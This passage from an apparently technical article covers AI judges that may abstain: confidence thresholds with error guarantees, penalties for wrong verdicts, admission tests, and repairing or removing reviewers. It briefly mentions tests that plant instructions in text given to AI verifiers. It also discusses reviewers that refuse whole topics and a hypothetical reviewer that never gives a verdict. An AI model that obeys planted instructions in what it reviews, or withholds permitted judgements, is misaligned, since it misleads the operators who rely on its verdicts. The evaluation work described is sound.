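The forced-choice test of D has the same weakness. Suppose 20 of the 100 items are defensible either way, the people who labelled them rejected all 20, and D passes them. If D judges the other 80 correctly, it scores 80 out of 100 and, by the formula, knew the right verdict on only 60% of the items, even though it has made no clear mistake. The percentage partly measures how the labellers happened to settle doubtful cases.

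The paper recommends a clearly defined "maybe" option where possible. Otherwise, raters can list every rating they consider reasonable. Doing this for 100 items, alongside the forced ratings, recovered most of the benefit. An auditor could likewise ask D, in a separate call, to list every verdict it considers reasonable. If D lists only "reject" for an item, it has a judgement that it did not give. If D lists both verdicts, the auditor can ask people whether they also consider both reasonable, and if they do, D was right to abstain on that item.

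## Deciding when a reviewer may abstain and when to remove it

A reviewer that abstains on the right items can make a panel better. The selective reviewer in the first section is right on 66 of its 70 verdicts and skips 30 items. If a person who is right 95% of the time judges those 30, the two together should be right on 94 or 95 of the 100 items, compared with 82 for Reviewer A, which judges everything. The person alone would do about as well, but would have to judge all 100 items instead of 30.

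*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested such an arrangement with two AI judges that pick the better of two answers. Jev, which returns only a verdict and probabilities, judges every pair first. Its verdict stands if its probability, averaged over both orders of the answers, is at least 90%. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra decides, at about 277 times the price per judgement. Of 1,610 pairs, 31.5% went to GPT-6. The combination was right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone and 90.9% for Jev alone, and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone. The combination could beat both judges because they often err on different pairs.

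Having a reviewer abstain below a confidence threshold works only if it tends to be unsure when it is wrong. On general answers with no reference text, Jev matched the human labels 53.5% of the time but gave its verdicts an average probability of 91%. Its confidence didn't indicate which verdicts were wrong, so no threshold would have helped in that case.

### From a confidence score to a guarantee

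Selective evaluation turns this idea into a procedure with a limit on errors:

1. The reviewer gives a verdict and a confidence score for each item, such as the probability of the chosen verdict.
2. The operator runs it on calibration items, which have known labels and come from the same source as future items.
3. For each possible threshold, the operator counts the verdicts at or above it, $n$, and the wrong ones among them, $w$.
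4. The operator calculates the highest true error rate $U$ that is still plausible given those counts.
5. The operator picks the threshold that accepts the most verdicts while keeping $U$ at or below a target $\alpha$.
6. In use, verdicts below the threshold become abstentions.

The bound in step 4 is the solution of

$$\Pr\big(\text{Bin}(n, U) \le w\big) = \delta$$

where $\text{Bin}(n, U)$ is the number of errors in $n$ verdicts with error rate $U$, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low, often 5%. The selective reviewer made 4 errors in 70 verdicts, or 5.7%, but its $U$ is 12.6%. It would meet a target of 15% but not one of 10%.

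With no errors, $U$ is $1 - \delta^{1/n}$. Meeting a 10% target then requires at least 29 accepted verdicts, and meeting a 5% target requires at least 59. Reviewer D has no accepted verdicts, so its $U$ is 100% and it cannot meet any lower target.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, introduced this method for AI judges. To get a confidence score, they prompt the judge five times, each time with five example preferences from a different human annotator, and average the probabilities. The score is low when these simulated annotators disagree. They test thresholds from the strictest to the loosest and stop at the first failure, so they need no correction for the number of thresholds tried. If the first judge's score is too low, the system uses a stronger judge, and if the last judge's score is also too low, the system abstains.

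In one test, three older models (Mistral 7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4) chose the better of two summaries. The target was 90% agreement with the human majority, with $\delta$ at 10%. Jung and colleagues ran the test 1,000 times, each with a new random set of 500 calibration items.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accepted when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
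| GPT-4, threshold set from the observed error rate, without a bound | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, thresholds set with the bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last two rows have nearly the same coverage, but only the method with the bound is reliable. The second row also shows that a model's 90% confidence doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right.

The system also abstained sensibly, skipping pairs on which people agreed less. In a test on chatbot conversations, Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions per pair. On average, 90.2% of people sided with the majority on the pairs the system judged, and 81.5% on those it skipped. The skipped pairs did not differ significantly from the others in relative length or shared wording, so the system wasn't just avoiding pairs that looked alike.

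Later work mostly changes parts of this method. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) replaces the simulated annotators with a learned confidence score and reaches the target more often. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) narrows several answers to a shortlist, then certifies one of them or abstains.

### Searching before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, August 2026) adds a web search step for judges that lack knowledge. The judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its uncertainty is above a first threshold, the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the top three results. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, the judge abstains. Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, with error targets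 from 5% to 25%.

For one judge, Qwen3-8B, at a 20% error target, the second attempt raised coverage from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Badshah and colleagues credit the retrieved evidence, and write that controls without retrieval reached at most 7%. But another control in their table, which used the search prompt without any search results, reached 57%, so about three quarters of the gain on this dataset came without retrieved evidence. Changing the prompt alone seems to have made the judge's confidence much more useful.

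Also, the guarantee holds only for a pair of thresholds fixed beforehand, as the paper's appendix discusses. The main results use the best of many pairs, which may have met the error target by luck. A strict correction for this search cut coverage at the 20% error target from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. The correction is too harsh, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same items, and the observed error rates stayed within the targets without it. But for this method, the guarantee is fully proven only for the lower coverage figures.

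### Guarantees at zero coverage

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a related rule for judges that compare two answers. A threshold is acceptable if

$$\sum_{\text{accepted}} (e_i - \alpha) \le -1$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if verdict $i$ on the calibration set is wrong and 0 if it is right. With a 10% target, each right verdict earns 0.1 and each wrong one costs 0.9, and the total must reach 1. The resulting guarantee is weaker than Jung and colleagues', because it limits the error rate on average over calibration sets, not with high probability for each one. If no threshold passes, the rule tells the judge to abstain on every item.

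That instruction is safe, but it makes the judge equivalent to reviewer D, except with a formal guarantee. The guarantee that at most 10% of accepted verdicts are wrong always holds when there are no accepted verdicts. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, with a 5% target and answers from Qwen3-8B, coverage rounded to 0% in 8 of the 16 combinations of judge and dataset. The results table lists an error rate of 0.00 for these cases, although the rate is undefined if there are no verdicts.

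In a similar case, Li and colleagues tried PairRM, a small older ranking model, as the first judge in place of Jev. The only threshold that met their accuracy requirement sent every pair to GPT-6. The combination therefore differed from GPT-6 by 0.00 points (95% interval 0.00 to 0.00), which looks like a perfect result even though the rule used none of the verdicts PairRM gave.

An error target therefore means little without the coverage next to it. The full relationship is a curve. To draw it, one sorts a reviewer's verdicts from the most to the least confident and accepts them one at a time. After $k$ of $N$ items, coverage is $k/N$ and the error rate is

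$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}$$

where $e_{(i)}$ is 1 if the $i$-th most confident verdict is wrong. With a useful confidence score, the curve starts low and climbs to the reviewer's overall error rate at full coverage. With a useless one, it is roughly flat. D has no verdicts to sort, so it has no curve.

The next table gives points on three such curves, from *SCOPE* (the first column of results) and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (the other two).

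| Highest error rate allowed | Llama 3.1 70B, chatbot answers | Qwen3-8B with search, TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B with search, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% coverage | 12% | 0% |
| 10% | 54% | 63% | 4% |
| 15% | 79% | 91% | 49% |
| 20% | 95% | 100% | 74% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

On HotpotQA, tightening the target from 15% to 10% eliminates nearly all the coverage. An operator who saw only the 10% guarantee would not know that the judge skips 96 of every 100 items.

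Comparing two reviewers at different points on their curves is misleading. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) reports that one program for checking maths answers could handle only 30.9% of them and was right on 98.2% of those, while another handled all of them and was right on 89.5%. The first therefore gave a right verdict on about 30% of the full set. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares systems at equal coverage, and also by the area under the whole curve, where lower is better.

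These guarantees all assume that future items resemble the calibration items. Moderate changes did little harm in two tests. Jung and colleagues' system still met its targets in more than 90% of runs when the answers came from models absent from the calibration set. The thresholds in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* held after three months, even though most search results had changed. But a limit on the average error can hide a bad result on one kind of item. Li and colleagues chose a threshold for another fallback judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 96 pairs, only 32 of them hard. On new pairs, the combination was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on the easier set but 4.8 points less accurate on the harder one.

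### What a wrong verdict should cost

A scoring rule can encourage a reviewer to abstain or remove any benefit from abstaining. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong verdict −$c$. (Here $c$ is the penalty for an error, not for an abstention as in the comparison of reviewers above.) Reviewer A has 82 right verdicts and 18 wrong ones, so it scores 82 − 18$c$. Reviewer E, which judged only half the items, scores 47 − 3$c$. Reviewer D never gives a verdict, so it scores 0 whatever the value of $c$.

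| Penalty $c$ | A | E | D | Confidence above which a verdict pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 64 | 44 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 28 | 38 | 0 | 75% |
| 5 | −8 | 32 | 0 | 83% |
| 20 | −278 | −13 | 0 | 95% |

E scores higher than A when $c$ is above 2.33, and D scores higher than A when $c$ is above 4.56. Above 15.67, D scores highest of the three. Adjusting a reviewer's prompt to maximise its score under such a rule could produce a reviewer that never answers.

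The last column follows from the expected score. A verdict with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty for wrong verdicts, guessing is never worse than abstaining, so a reviewer that maximizes its score will never abstain. When the only verdicts are "pass" and "reject", the more likely one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so abstaining can score better than guessing only if the penalty is above 1.

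The right penalty depends on what mistakes and referrals cost. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this trade-off to work by Chow in 1970. If a wrong verdict costs $L$ and passing an item to someone else costs $R$, a referral is worthwhile when $(1-p)L$ is greater than $R$. This matches the scoring rule if

$$c = \frac{L}{R} - 1$$

Suppose an error costs $50 and having a person check costs $10. Then $c$ is 4, and the reviewer should give a verdict only when it is at least 80% sure. If the person is wrong 5% of the time, each referral costs $12.50 on average, and $c$ falls to 3.

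When D outscores A, sending every item to a person costs less than relying on A. This doesn't justify keeping D, because the items could go straight to the person without it.

The two kinds of error may need different thresholds. If a false pass costs $200, a false rejection $20 and a referral $10, the reviewer should pass an item only when the chance of a fault is below 5%, but it can reject one when a fault is more likely than not. Many operators won't know these costs. Li and colleagues instead allow accuracy to fall at most two points below the stronger judge's and choose the cheapest threshold within that limit. With about 100 labelled items, basing that choice on a cautious lower bound rather than the observed accuracy cut the risk of a larger loss from about 45% to about 5%.

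### Admitting a reviewer

Before a reviewer joins a panel, it should pass tests whose limits the operator has fixed in advance. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) describes unusually strict tests for three AI verifiers that compare two texts and score them on several criteria. In most tests, the texts differ by one known change, such as an added sentence or a wrong answer replacing the right one, and the score for the matching criterion should move in the right direction. Other tests change only the formatting, reverse the order of the texts or plant instructions to the verifier. Mahato required at least two verifiers from different model families to pass every test. The table gives the main results on the second of two test sets.

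| Test | Limit | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid replies | at least 98% | 84.0% | 97.6% | 82.1% |
| Missing or abstaining | at most 10% | at least 16.0% | at least 2.4% | at least 17.9% |
| Score moves in the right direction | at least 90% | 59.4% | 36.1% | 40.6% |
| The same, on the worst criterion | at least 80% | 21.8% | 0.0% | 10.3% |
| Treats reformatted text as equivalent | at least 80% | 95.7% | 83.5% | 99.0% |
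| Verdict changes when the order is reversed | at most 10% | 20.1% | 14.2% | 13.4% |

The second row follows from the first, since every invalid reply is a missing verdict. All three verifiers failed, so Mahato published no conclusions that depended on their scores. The limits were design choices, but most of the accuracy results are so far below them that somewhat looser limits would not have changed the outcome.

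Gemini had the fewest missing verdicts but was the least accurate of the three verifiers. Selecting by coverage alone would probably have kept it and excluded the other two. Ignoring coverage is an equally easy mistake. On the first test set, a majority vote of the three verifiers was right on 96.3% of the pairs it settled, but on only 71.4% of all pairs, including the 93 it left unsettled.

An ordinary panel can use a simpler set of tests, as long as it includes several kinds:

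- **Coverage.** If a person can check 20 of every 100 items, the reviewer must judge at least 80. A reviewer that meets this minimum would skip the first five items about once in 3,000 times, if the items are in random order. Five abstentions in a row are therefore enough to stop D.
- **Known-answer items.** Twenty good and twenty faulty items, with abstentions counted as failures, are enough for a first check. But even a perfect score on 20 items is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.
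- **Stability.** The reviewer should give the same verdict when the same item comes back in a different order or wording. Changes matter most when the reviewer is confident. Only 3 of Jev's 95 changes under reversed order came with a confidence of 90% or more, compared with 70% of those by another judge, Qwen3.5. D would pass this test perfectly, so it is useful only alongside the other two.

The operator should also monitor coverage after admitting a reviewer. If a reviewer normally abstains on 5% of items, 12 or more abstentions would occur by chance in only about 0.4% of 100-item batches, so 12 is a reasonable alarm threshold. The operator should count abstentions separately for each topic and each system under test, because an overall rate of 5% could hide a refusal to judge one system at all. A sudden fall in abstentions is also worth checking, since a fallback model may have started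 answering or the software may have started recording abstentions as rejections.

### Repair or removal

Removing D from the worked example does not reduce accuracy. But D's model might be a good judge under different instructions, and another of Mahato's experiments shows how much the reply format can matter. The same three models judged 240 pairs in both orders, or 480 judgements each, under six formats. The table shows three of the formats, and each cell gives the number of correct verdicts out of the number of usable ones.

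| Format | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores on all criteria at once | 340 of 476 | 169 of 475 | 258 of 432 |
| "More", "less" or "same" on one criterion | 374 of 463 | 297 of 438 | 361 of 476 |
| The same, plus an exact quotation of the changed text | 3 of 3 | 188 of 200 | 421 of 427 |

In the last format, Claude lost 477 of its 480 verdicts. This is the closest documented case to a reviewer with no verdicts, ahead of Palmyra X5 and the Claude reviewer in the proof search. The lost replies had failed a strict format check, so the model had not necessarily declined to judge. The three remaining verdicts were all correct, which gave it a selective accuracy of 100%.

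Removing Claude because of that result would have been a mistake, since a simpler format recovered 460 verdicts. Its selective accuracy fell to 81%, but it gave 371 more correct verdicts. For o4-mini, however, the strict format was the best of the six. Each reviewer needs its own test because a change that helps one can hurt another.

A sensible order is to find the cause of the abstentions, make one change, and repeat the admission tests with fresh items. The new verdicts need checking against ground truth, because a prompt that only forbids abstaining can produce guesses. Any confidence threshold also needs recalibrating, because Li and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities shifted by several percentage points when they asked for the same judgement in a different output format.

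If a reviewer abstains because it refuses the task, rewording the prompt may not help, but the reviewer need not be removed entirely. One that refuses only medical items can keep judging the rest if the panel has a named substitute for the medical ones. A reviewer that still fails after one or two attempts to fix it should be removed. The smaller panel then needs a new voting rule, and it must rescore earlier systems before anyone compares them with later ones.

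Choosing replacements after seeing the results also creates bias. Suppose ten candidates to replace D are each right 82% of the time, with independent errors. On the same 100 items, the best of the ten will score about 88 on average through luck alone. Xin's study has this weakness. Xin assigns each type of maths answer to whichever program was most accurate on that type, then reports 97.1% accuracy at 55.6% coverage on the same labelled answers. Xin acknowledges this and recommends repeating the study on new data.

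Removing reviewers because they disagree with the expected result can produce almost any conclusion. Removing them for low coverage is safer, provided the operator set the minimum beforehand, because the decision doesn't depend on which verdicts were right. Mahato applied a stricter version of this principle to the models under test. The one model chosen for a repeat experiment was unavailable, and the plan didn't allow a substitute, so the experiment has no result. Naming a substitute in the plan would have given the same protection and could have let the experiment go ahead.

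### What to report

A report on a panel whose reviewers may abstain should include:

- each reviewer's planned items, verdicts and missing verdicts, by cause
- the voting rule, what it does with a missing verdict, and the panel's score if every missing verdict were a pass or a rejection
- coverage next to every accuracy figure, with the actual counts
- for any guarantee, the error target, the number of calibration items, the number of accepted verdicts and how the operator chose the threshold
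- the assumed costs of an error and a referral
- who judged the skipped items, and how accurate the whole system was
- the admission tests, the date on which the operator fixed their limits, and every reviewer that failed
- every repair, removal or replacement, with the results of the original panel alongside the new ones
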